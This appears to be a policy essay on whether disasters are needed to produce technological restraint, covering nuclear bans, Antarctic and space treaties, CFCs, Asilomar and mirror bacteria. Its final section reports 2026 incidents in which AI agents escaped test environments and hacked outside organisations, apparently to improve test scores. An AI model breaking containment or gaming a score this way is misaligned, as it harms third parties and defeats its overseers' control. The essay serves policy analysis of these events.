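| Switzerland | Referendum called for February 2027 | Ban in force but under challenge |
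| Taiwan | Restart plan reviewed, September 2026 | Phase-out completed, reversal under way |
| Japan | Reactor restarts since 2015 | No ban, shutdown partly reversed |
| Denmark | Study of new reactors, from 2025 | Exclusion in force at the start of the study |
| Germany | Last reactors closed, April 2023 | Ban in force in early 2026 |

Public memory of disasters cannot easily explain why some restraints last longer than others. Denmark's exclusion of nuclear power has outlasted Belgium's phase-out law, although Danish legislators acted before Chernobyl. Germany and Switzerland both changed policy after Fukushima, but only Switzerland's parliament has voted to reverse that change. Switzerland still has four working reactors, whereas supporters of nuclear power in Germany would have to start almost from nothing.

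### The Antarctic and cloning bans

In 2016, twenty-five years after the ban on mining in Antarctica was adopted, the 29 consultative parties that manage the continent met in Santiago and unanimously agreed on a resolution expressing their "firm commitment" to keeping the ban. The United States, one of the last countries to accept the ban in 1991, proposed the resolution, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016). The parties also wanted to correct media reports that the ban would expire in 2048.

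The resolution is weak evidence that the 1989 oil spills still keep the ban in place. Maritime Professional's account of the decision emphasises science, peace and the protection of wilderness, credits Australia, France and years of campaigning by ASOC, and mentions neither spill. People can protect a place because they value it, even if they have forgotten the accident that once made it seem vulnerable.

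Low demand explains the ban's survival at least as well as the memory of disaster does. A government gives up little by reaffirming a ban on mines that nobody is trying to open, and any of the original consultative parties can veto a repeal. Memory, the veto and low demand all predict that the ban will survive for now. A real test of these explanations would come if a company found a valuable deposit and a powerful government wanted to extract it.

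The shock of Dolly the sheep may have helped bring about bans on human cloning, but the lack of demand for cloned children could explain just as well why the bans have lasted. Research cloning, which had organised defenders, escaped a worldwide ban even while Dolly was still fresh in people's minds.

A nuclear ban can also last because companies have little interest in building reactors. The Swiss electricity company Axpo considers the political, regulatory and financial risks of a new reactor too great to make one a priority, and its competitor Alpiq says the question does not arise under present conditions. Michel expects no new Swiss reactor before 2045. The ban may therefore have been in force during some years when nobody would have built a reactor anyway.

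### How many years to credit to the event

The time between an accident and a serious attempt at repeal gives an upper limit on how long the accident kept the restraint in place. Italy's government was planning new reactors again by 2010, about 24 years after Chernobyl. Fukushima stopped that attempt, and the next law came fifteen years later. In Switzerland, fifteen years also passed between Fukushima and parliament's vote to lift the ban. Sweden reversed its phase-out in 2010, thirty years after the referendum that followed Three Mile Island, but Chernobyl had renewed public opposition during that period.

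The direct effect on voters seems to be much shorter. Mehic compared Swedish municipalities and found that Chernobyl's fallout affected the Green vote until 1994, eight years after the accident. The comparison measured only the extra effect of local contamination, not the fear that all Swedes shared. Nationally, 57 per cent still favoured a nuclear phase-out in 1998, but support fell by 23 points over the next five years, though the accident's record had not improved.

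A major nuclear accident can probably keep a restraint in place by itself for about ten years, plausibly five to fifteen. This estimate is a judgement based on a few countries, mostly European, and a single nuclear technology. After the first decade or so, the restraint depends increasingly on legal obstacles, political parties and how much anyone wants to use what it forbids. Some of these factors may themselves result from the accident. For example, Chernobyl strengthened several Green parties, which kept opposing nuclear power after other people had lost interest.

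A new accident can renew the effect, as Fukushima did in Italy just when Chernobyl's influence was fading. The Swiss referendum in 2027 may be a weak test of how long the memory lasts without a new accident, even if no better test is available. As long as Swiss utilities have no plans to build reactors, voters can keep the ban and give up little in the short term, whether or not they still think about Fukushima.

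## Restraints adopted before any disaster

Austria turned away from nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident, and Denmark did so before Chernobyl. Other governments and groups of scientists have given up weapons, chemicals and experiments before anyone had seen their worst effects. These cases suggest that restraint doesn't require a disaster, although a smaller or forgotten event may have prompted a decision that looks purely far-sighted.

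### Austria's finished reactor

Austria's first nuclear power station met hardly any opposition when it was planned in the late 1960s. The Social Democrats (SPÖ), the conservative People's Party (ÖVP), employers and unions all supported it. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* reports that more than half of the people living near the Zwentendorf site still favoured the plant in the early 1970s, and over 30 per cent were indifferent.

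Opposition grew out of local disputes. In the western province of Vorarlberg, about 20,000 people demonstrated against a reactor planned just across the Swiss border. Campaigners formed a national movement in 1976, and that autumn the government started holding public information evenings, assuming that critics knew too little. Opponents filled the halls, and the national media reported on ordinary citizens challenging the experts. Nuclear Heritage Network's *Anti-nuclear Movement in Austria* lists among the campaigners' arguments that a catastrophe would require evacuating several cities, which they considered impossible. The Zwentendorf plant is about 35 kilometres from Vienna.

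By 1978 the reactor was ready to start, so the government could hardly put off the decision. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky of the SPÖ had a majority in parliament but wanted the ÖVP to share the responsibility. The ÖVP's leader, Josef Taus, accepted nuclear power in principle but said safety questions remained open. Kreisky then called a referendum for 5 November. According to the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, the strongest argument for a Yes vote was the money already spent on the plant.

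Polls had shown a clear majority in favour, but 50.5 per cent voted No, a margin of about 30,000 votes on a turnout of 64.1 per cent. In December parliament unanimously banned the use of nuclear power.

Party rivalry probably decided the result. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. hdgö's *1974–1978*, a page by Austria's museum of contemporary history, describes the ÖVP turning anti-nuclear overnight and its members campaigning harder after this hint. Bayer gives a more cautious account, in which the ÖVP told its supporters to follow their consciences and many who favoured nuclear power stayed at home. Fear of an accident explains less than the campaign's arguments might suggest, since 55.4 per cent of voters in Vienna, near the reactor, wanted to open it, while 84.4 per cent in distant Vorarlberg did not.

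The 1977 accident that closed a reactor at Bohunice, in neighbouring Czechoslovakia, could be an overlooked shock. The Los Angeles Times (1991) later reported it, but nothing in Bayer's history connects it with the Austrian vote, and the communist authorities had little reason to publicise it. The Three Mile Island accident happened almost five months after the vote. Austria therefore seems to have adopted its restraint without a disaster, though the margin was so small that even a minor influence could have changed the outcome.

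### Denmark, and what Chernobyl added in both countries

Danish electricity companies wanted reactors after the 1973 oil crisis, when the country depended heavily on imported oil. A campaign group founded in 1974 first asked for a delay, and in 1976 the government postponed the necessary legislation. Meanwhile, the companies converted power stations to coal, and Denmark began to produce oil and gas from the North Sea. In March 1985 parliament instructed the government to plan the country's energy without nuclear power.

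Denmark had no nuclear plant to close, whereas Austria had to write off a finished one. Each year of delay also made reactors less necessary, because the power companies invested in alternatives. Three Mile Island may have strengthened Danish opposition, since it happened between the postponement and the final decision, but it can't explain the postponement itself, which began three years earlier. The Swedish reactors at Barsebäck, within sight of Copenhagen, had also given Danes a reason to imagine an accident they had never experienced.

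After Chernobyl, the Danish parliament pressed Sweden to close Barsebäck. At home there was little left to decide.

The accident mattered more in Austria, where the restraint had nearly failed. Polls moved clearly in favour of nuclear power in the early 1980s. In 1980 trade unions led a fairly successful petition for it, while a petition against it did worse than its organisers had hoped. On 21 March 1985 the SPÖ proposed a second referendum and won the vote in parliament by 91 to 90, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Bayer found no evidence that the anti-nuclear movement influenced this attempt, which failed because the parties could not agree.

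That same month the plant's owners decided to wind up the company and sell what they could. Chernobyl therefore did not keep Zwentendorf shut, although the museum credits it with ending later plans to open the plant. The accident mainly affected the political parties. Within days of learning how serious it was, both main presidential candidates called for a final end to the project, as did the mayor of Vienna and the SPÖ chancellor, Fred Sinowatz. Some of them belonged to the party that had tried to reopen the question a year earlier.

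Chernobyl also changed how Austrians remembered their 1978 vote. According to BMLUK's *35 years of Chernobyl*, an account by the Austrian environment ministry, fallout hit Austria harder than most of central Europe, and many Austrians felt vindicated in their decision. Bayer argues that politicians turned a narrow and disputed result into a story about national character. In 1999 parliament made the ban constitutional law with the *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich*, which forbids building a nuclear power plant or starting an existing one. In April 2026 the Green politician Lukas Hammer cited Chernobyl's fortieth anniversary in parliament and urged Austria to hold to that law. Austria had adopted its restraint before Chernobyl, but the accident strengthened it and has helped to anchor it since.

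### Rivals in Antarctica and in orbit

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Twelve states signed it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven countries that claim territory there. The mining ban of 1991 is a separate restraint.

Each rival gained more from keeping the others out than it lost by staying out itself. A base in Antarctica would have been expensive to supply and of little military use, but neither superpower wanted the other to have one. The treaty let each state inspect the others' stations, so nobody had to rely on trust. Scientists from the twelve countries had already worked together in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year. The end of that research programme in December 1958 put useful time pressure on governments, because they needed a new arrangement if the cooperation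 was to continue.

The closest thing to a local shock came in 1952, when Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay, hurting nobody. The ban on nuclear explosions was more plausibly a response to a shock, since an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 had contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and made fallout a worldwide concern. That may explain this clause, but it doesn't explain why the superpowers gave up military bases.

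There is a stronger case that an overlooked shock contributed to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to put nuclear weapons into orbit or station them on the Moon. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. The explosion put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and left a belt of radiation that damaged several satellites. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. In August 1963 the superpowers and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water, and two months later the United Nations called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

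In 1960, before the test, President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed extending the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space. The events of 1962 probably hastened an agreement that already suited both sides, because a bomb in orbit was harder to control and less accurate than a missile on the ground. The treaty also did not restrict those missiles, even though they pass through space. The treaty's future is less secure than that of the Antarctic ban. In April 2024, after the United States had accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty.

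### Lasers designed to blind

In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had used such weapons to blind soldiers on a large scale.

Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then gathered doctors, lawyers and laser specialists to study it. They could describe precisely how a short pulse would burn the retina before the victim could blink. No surgeon could repair the damage, and a soldier might lose his sight in an instant and live without it for fifty years. People find this easier to imagine than a probability of reactor failure. A conference to review the wider treaty on inhumane weapons, scheduled for 1995, gave campaigners a date to work towards.

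At an arms fair that year, a Chinese company offered a laser for damaging eyesight, which was something like a capability demonstration. American laser programmes were also becoming public. These developments showed that the weapon was close to ordinary use and may have convinced hesitant governments that it might soon be used against their own troops. But the Red Cross had already been campaigning against such weapons for years.

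The deciding factor was probably that armies gave up little by accepting the ban. They already had many ways to disable a soldier, and the protocol allowed them to keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling an enemy, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. The United States had been reluctant to accept a ban, but changed its policy shortly before the conference and cancelled one of its laser weapons. The protocol is narrow and doesn't forbid research or possession, but it has lasted, and more than a hundred states have joined.

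### CFCs before and after the ozone hole

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which the Montreal Protocol later phased out, were dangerous because they were so stable. The gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. One chlorine atom could then destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

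This was a forecast, as nobody had yet measured the damage. A review by the American National Academy of Sciences broadly supported it in 1976, and environmental groups publicised the danger. In 1978 the forecast led the United States to ban CFCs as propellants in nearly all spray cans, though no disaster had occurred. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

The ban covered aerosol sprays, the use of CFCs that was easiest to give up. Many shoppers had already stopped buying them, and manufacturers could replace CFCs with other gases or a simple pump. Companies kept using CFCs in refrigerators and foam, where substitutes were harder to find, and by the mid-1980s world production had recovered much of its earlier loss.

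Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The convention committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of events that activists have used to argue for controls on technologies, lists both the convention and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as results of the discovery, which cannot be right for the convention.

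The ozone hole probably helped produce the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. But scientists had not fully established the cause of the hole when governments signed in September 1987, and the negotiators relied mainly on older forecasts of ozone loss. Stronger evidence that CFCs were responsible appeared over the following months. In 1990 governments tightened the Protocol to require a complete phase-out.

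Self-interest made the agreement easier. American officials estimated that the Protocol would bring their country benefits worth roughly $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Even a tenth of that benefit would have exceeded the cost. The restraint on CFCs began with a forecast of ozone loss, and the ozone hole then strengthened it.

### From recombinant DNA to mirror bacteria

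Scientists have twice, fifty years apart, tried to stop dangerous biological experiments before anyone got hurt. The first attempt concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread the genes, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain kinds of work until they had discussed the risks.

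About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The meeting largely ended the restraint, replacing the moratorium with safety rules that required stronger precautions for riskier experiments and left only the most dangerous ones off limits. For most of the work it covered, the moratorium had lasted about seven months. Even so, people sometimes cite the meeting as a success for scientists who recognised a danger in advance, as MIRI, an American research institute on AI risk, notes. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* traces the biosafety levels that laboratories now use to the discussions at Asilomar.

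Mirror bacteria are a current test of whether restraint can come before a disaster. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism could escape many of the defences that control ordinary bacteria. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise their targets partly by shape, so mirror bacteria might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop them.

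The authors thought that building a mirror cell was at least ten years away. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some of the authors were giving up their own project, since they had worked towards a mirror cell.

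Proponents of restraint on mirror bacteria held meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to win wider support. The harder question now is which research to restrict. Mirror ribosomes, which would build mirror proteins, have uses in research but would also bring a complete mirror cell closer. As of late 2026, the restraint still seems to depend on voluntary commitments and funders' choices, with no binding international ban. Nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium.

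The campaign against creating living mirror bacteria has the advantage of timing, because no company sells a product that depends on them and few scientists have built a career on them. Its weakness, which Asilomar did not share, is that scientists cannot test the danger gradually. A small experiment with recombinant DNA could show whether the altered bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but a living mirror bacterium might be too dangerous to test, so an honest sceptic may stay unconvinced.

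### What took the place of a shock

A trusted forecast was the main reason for restraint on CFCs and is nearly the only reason for restraint on mirror bacteria. Forecasts are persuasive when the people making them have something to lose by doing so, as Berg and the mirror-cell researchers did. They are also easier to believe when they describe a mechanism that others can check. Laboratories could measure the specific reactions that Molina and Rowland described, whereas Austrian experts could only disagree about how likely an accident was.

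A vivid picture of the harm helps the public care about a forecast. The prospects of permanent blindness and skin cancer were effective in this way. The threat to Vienna was less effective, at least among the city's residents.

A deadline for a decision can replace a disaster as a source of attention, because people must decide while they are still interested. Austria's finished reactor, the 1995 weapons conference and the end of the Geophysical Year all created such deadlines. But deadlines do not favour either side. Austrians nearly opened their reactor, and campaigners in Denmark succeeded by delaying the decision.

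Mutual denial, in which rivals give up a technology on condition that the others do too, is the substitute for a disaster that least resembles one, because it works without public alarm. It requires rivals who fear each other's use of the technology more than they want to use it themselves, and some way to detect cheating. It explains the restraint in Antarctica and much of the Outer Space Treaty, but none of the nuclear power cases, where Austria had nothing to gain from a neighbour's restraint in exchange for its own.

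Finally, abstaining cost little in almost every case. The exception was Zwentendorf, which cost 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion), including upkeep and winding-up. Even there, Austria had plentiful hydropower, and its electricity companies had initially been less keen on reactors than scientists and politicians were. Low cost may be more a precondition for restraint than a substitute for disaster, because the other factors rarely led to restraint without it.

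### Whether an event was needed after all

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke, 2021) suggests that foresight alone may not be enough to produce restraint. Loke looked for cases in which scientists or companies had limited a risky technology with little government involvement, and from twenty candidates chose six that resembled AI development and were well enough documented. In the successful cases, events had made the risk seem plausible. Where few events had done so, as in nanotechnology, the effort failed.

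The two most successful cases were Asilomar and the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany. Szilard asked colleagues to withhold their results, and he succeeded as the war and the threat of a German advantage became more serious. However, his campaign achieved secrecy rather than restraint, since the Americans went on to build the bomb.

The events that led to Asilomar were a capability demonstration, in which experiments by Berg and others produced potentially hazardous results, and a new international norm against biological weapons. Scientists also wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders, and other shocks may have contributed to that threat. In 1972 Americans learned that government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and in 1974 Congress passed a law to protect the subjects of medical research.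 The scandal had nothing to do with recombinant DNA, but it made it easier to believe that Congress would step in.

A shock in one field can evidently increase opposition to a technology in another. AI Impacts links the growth of European opposition to genetically modified crops in the late 1990s to mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep, although neither involved such crops. Anyone checking whether a shock preceded a restraint therefore has to look beyond the restrained technology.

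Loke acknowledges that his finding has limits. He spent only an hour or two on each candidate, several of the six cases come from biotechnology, and he is wary of claiming causes. His other factors include a small field, support from respected scientists, and journals or large customers able to enforce a rule. The best cases had nearly all of them, so it is hard to say how much the event contributed. His study also leaves out treaties and referendums. Most importantly, he counts a war, a treaty or a laboratory result as an event, so his evidence suggests that people need a reason to take a danger seriously, but not necessarily a disaster.

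| Case | Main substitute for a shock | Possible hidden shock | How well it survives the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Forced decision and party rivalry | Bohunice accident, with no known link | Well, but nearly reversed before Chernobyl |
| Denmark, 1985 | Delay and cheap alternatives | Three Mile Island | Fairly well, since postponement came first |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Mutual denial | Fallout from nuclear tests | Well |
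| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Mutual denial | Starfish Prime and the Cuban crisis | Partly |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Scientists' forecast | Berg's experiments | Poorly, and mostly temporary |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Vivid harm and low cost | A weapon on sale | Well, but narrow |
| CFCs, from 1978 | Trusted forecast | None for spray cans, the ozone hole for Montreal | Well for spray cans, partly for Montreal |
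| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Trusted forecast and low cost | None apparent | Well so far, but voluntary and recent |

The Antarctic Treaty and the spray-can ban are the best evidence that governments can adopt a firm restraint without a shock. The treaty required rivals whose interests matched, while the ban required a convincing scientific argument and a substitute that was already available.

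### Restraints that leave little trace

These cases may understate how often restraint comes without a disaster, because people are more likely to remember the weapons that states built than the ones they abandoned. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. More than thirty countries started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most abandoned it.

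A historian who finds an abandoned project may assume that it could never have worked, and so miss a deliberate choice to stop. A historian can just as easily see restraint in a project that ended largely for other reasons. American engineers worked on a nuclear-powered aircraft for years, but cost and technical trouble did much to end the project, along with fear of a crash. Historians therefore need to check why each project stopped before counting it as a case of restraint.

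Sweden's decision to abandon its nuclear weapons programme is one of the clearer cases. By the late 1950s the country had most of what it needed to make a bomb, but it formally gave up the idea in 1968. The governing Social Democrats were divided, a weapons programme would have taken money from the welfare state, and a small arsenal might have made Sweden a target. Protesters also helped turn opinion against the bomb. Sweden had not suffered a nuclear disaster, but everyone in the debate knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

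## What the AI incidents of 2026 have led to

In July 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. By early December the episode had contributed to inquiries, many bills and a few pauses by the companies themselves, but it had not led to a national law against building more powerful systems. That could still change, because five months is a short time for a legislature. Switzerland took six years to turn its reaction to Fukushima into a ban on new nuclear plants.

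### ChatGPT and the summits that followed

AI had already had one shock before 2026, the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the technology's arrival on the national stage to that launch. The launch demonstrated a capability, as Dolly's birth had, but ChatGPT was also a product, and millions of people were soon using it.

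In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but the leading companies carried on. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi also produced only declarations and voluntary promises. The European Union passed a binding AI Act in 2024, which forbids a few uses of AI. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release led lawmakers to add rules for general-purpose systems.

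### The break-in and similar disclosures

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to score better on the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site.

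Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, and it reported a fourth case in September. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### The responses by date

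The table sorts the main responses into restraint, safety rules and statements. It lists inquiries separately because they may lead to any of these or to nothing. For the day-before test, the last column lists what already existed in early July.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind | What existed before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | "Kill switch" bill in the House of Representatives | Safety rule with a power to impose restraint, not passed | A June bill with a similar power |
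| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | Temporary restraint | No known plan to pause |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into the break-in | Inquiry | Nothing |
| September | Federal Trade Commission inquiry becomes public | Inquiry | Reportedly under way already |
| September | Bill to ban superintelligence | Restraint, not passed | Public campaign for a ban since 2025 |
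| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slower pace | Statement | Open letter of March 2023 |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models | Temporary restraint | No known plan to pause |
| 25 September | United States and China agree on a channel for AI incidents | Statement, aimed at safety | Talks on AI risk in 2024 |
| 29 September | White House accord with six technology companies | Voluntary safety rules | Similar company promises since 2023 |
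| 3 November | Voters pass more than 40 measures on data centres | Limits on construction | Local opposition to data centres |
| 20 November | US reports agreement with China on human involvement in military decisions | Statement of a narrow restraint | The September dialogue |

The clearest case of restraint that followed from the incidents is the pauses by AI companies. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got past its controls, OpenAI also paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

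These pauses were more like closing a reactor for repairs than phasing out nuclear power. Each company decided when to stop and could resume whenever it chose. In December, advocates of regulation told the Associated Press that the companies were still pressing ahead with more advanced models (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

The White House accord is weaker than its list of signatories suggests. President Donald Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, and it provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP notes that it opened the door to future regulation, but its measures are largely voluntary and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

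The agreement with China also has little substance. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for the incident line before the September summit, which ended without a formal agreement on AI. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

The line could still be useful. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined agents like OpenAI's getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government would have an obvious way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

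The November agreement comes closer to restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human was involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is Bessent's description of a conversation, and it does not define "major" or "involved". At the same summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

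### Which responses were already under way

The day-before test matters most for state law. California enacted its law on the most advanced AI models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar one that December. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These safety rules predate the break-in, so it cannot have caused them.

A federal proposal to let the government stop an AI project also reached Congress weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New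 Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills.

The incident may have made that proposal stricter. In November, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, Obernolte's co-author, was reworking the bill to expand incident reporting and to add audits where AI systems help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A stricter bill may therefore lose the Republican support that made it plausible.

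The kill-switch bill was unveiled two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The speed suggests that the sponsors already had much of the idea prepared, as policy entrepreneurs usually do. The break-in gave them a reason to present it that week.

The most far-reaching bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public. Campaigners had already called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, but one of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents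 had demonstrated that summer.

Hawley's inquiry and the company pauses were direct reactions to the incidents. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is harder to attribute to them, since Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI's disclosure.

By September, warnings from AI company employees offered another explanation, besides the break-in, for the push to restrain AI. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned early that month and warned that AI might wipe out humanity. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, according to Semafor's sources, his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill that three senators were negotiating. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) likewise attributes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace to warnings from current and former employees. The incidents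 may have made those warnings more believable, but Coxon's resignation seems to have influenced some senators more than the break-in did.

Two other pressures had little to do with runaway agents. Voters who restricted data centres in November were often worried about noise, electricity prices and the use of water and land. These measures may restrain AI by limiting where companies can build, but similar ones would have been likely without the break-in. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, which took it further than any frontier safety bill had come.

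The other pressure was a scandal. In late October, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that support for tighter controls on chip sales to China then grew quickly, and that leaders of both parties in the House backed adding the controls to the annual defence bill. Export controls deny a technology to a rival but leave the country that imposes them free to develop it, so the scandal shifted some of Congress's focus on AI towards staying ahead of China.

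### A warning shot or a badly contained test

Theo Bearman, who used to work on AI regulation for the British government, called the break-in "a quintessential warning shot", meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes an extreme future danger easier to see. Peter Wildeford, an American policy advocate, stressed that nobody had misused the system. It had attacked another company because that was the easiest way to get a good result. He concluded that testing a model just before release is not enough and the government needs to know what companies are building and running internally.

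Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". In her view, the system was doing a task its developers had set, and people who use these words are mistaking a faulty reward function (a badly chosen measure of success) for autonomy. She added that few people understand how limited the closed environments used in such tests are.

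Three months later, the journalist Eoin Higgins developed this criticism in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026). He argues that the agents either had permission to reach the outside server or faced inadequate barriers. He thinks excited coverage helped AI companies advertise their products' power. At a security conference in August, an OpenAI engineer had indeed called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security".

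Higgins also points out that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour but did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or how good the company's own investigation was. METR's report therefore cannot show how much poor containment was to blame.

The critics are right that containment failed, since the agents got out. Higgins goes too far in doubting that this was hacking, because OpenAI itself said that an agent had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The two readings also conflict less than they seem to, because better barriers might have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but the agents would still have been disposed to break into a company for a better score. The breaches at Anthropic make it harder to blame one careless team, though they could also mean that careless testing is common in the industry.

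If the barriers were at fault, the remedy is better barriers, as better training was after Three Mile Island. To argue for restraint, one must also claim that no company can reliably contain such systems. Few of those who raised the alarm in July went that far. Bearman asked for "meaningful regulation" and Wildeford for government oversight, both of which would let development continue. David Krueger, whose group Evitable wants to end the race to build AI that replaces people, was an exception. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew nearly the opposite lesson and called for broad access to AI so that every defender could use it.

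### Public opinion before and after July

Americans were uneasy about AI before the break-in. A Fox News poll in January found that 59 per cent of voters thought it was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71 per cent thought development was too fast. In late June, a Pew survey found 52 per cent more concerned than excited (TechSpot, *Pew survey*). Pew published its findings in August, so readers could easily mistake them for a reaction to the summer's news.

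In September, after the break-in, 64 per cent of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That is lower than YouGov's figure in May and higher than Fox's in January. The pollsters used different samples and wording, so the figures don't establish whether this opinion became more or less common, but they make a very large shift unlikely.

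Repeated questions from one pollster are better evidence. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of Americans who thought AI was harming society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since they first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point rise could be chance. The break-in was also already public at the time of the August poll, and the rise coincided with the resignation and the companies' calls for a slowdown.

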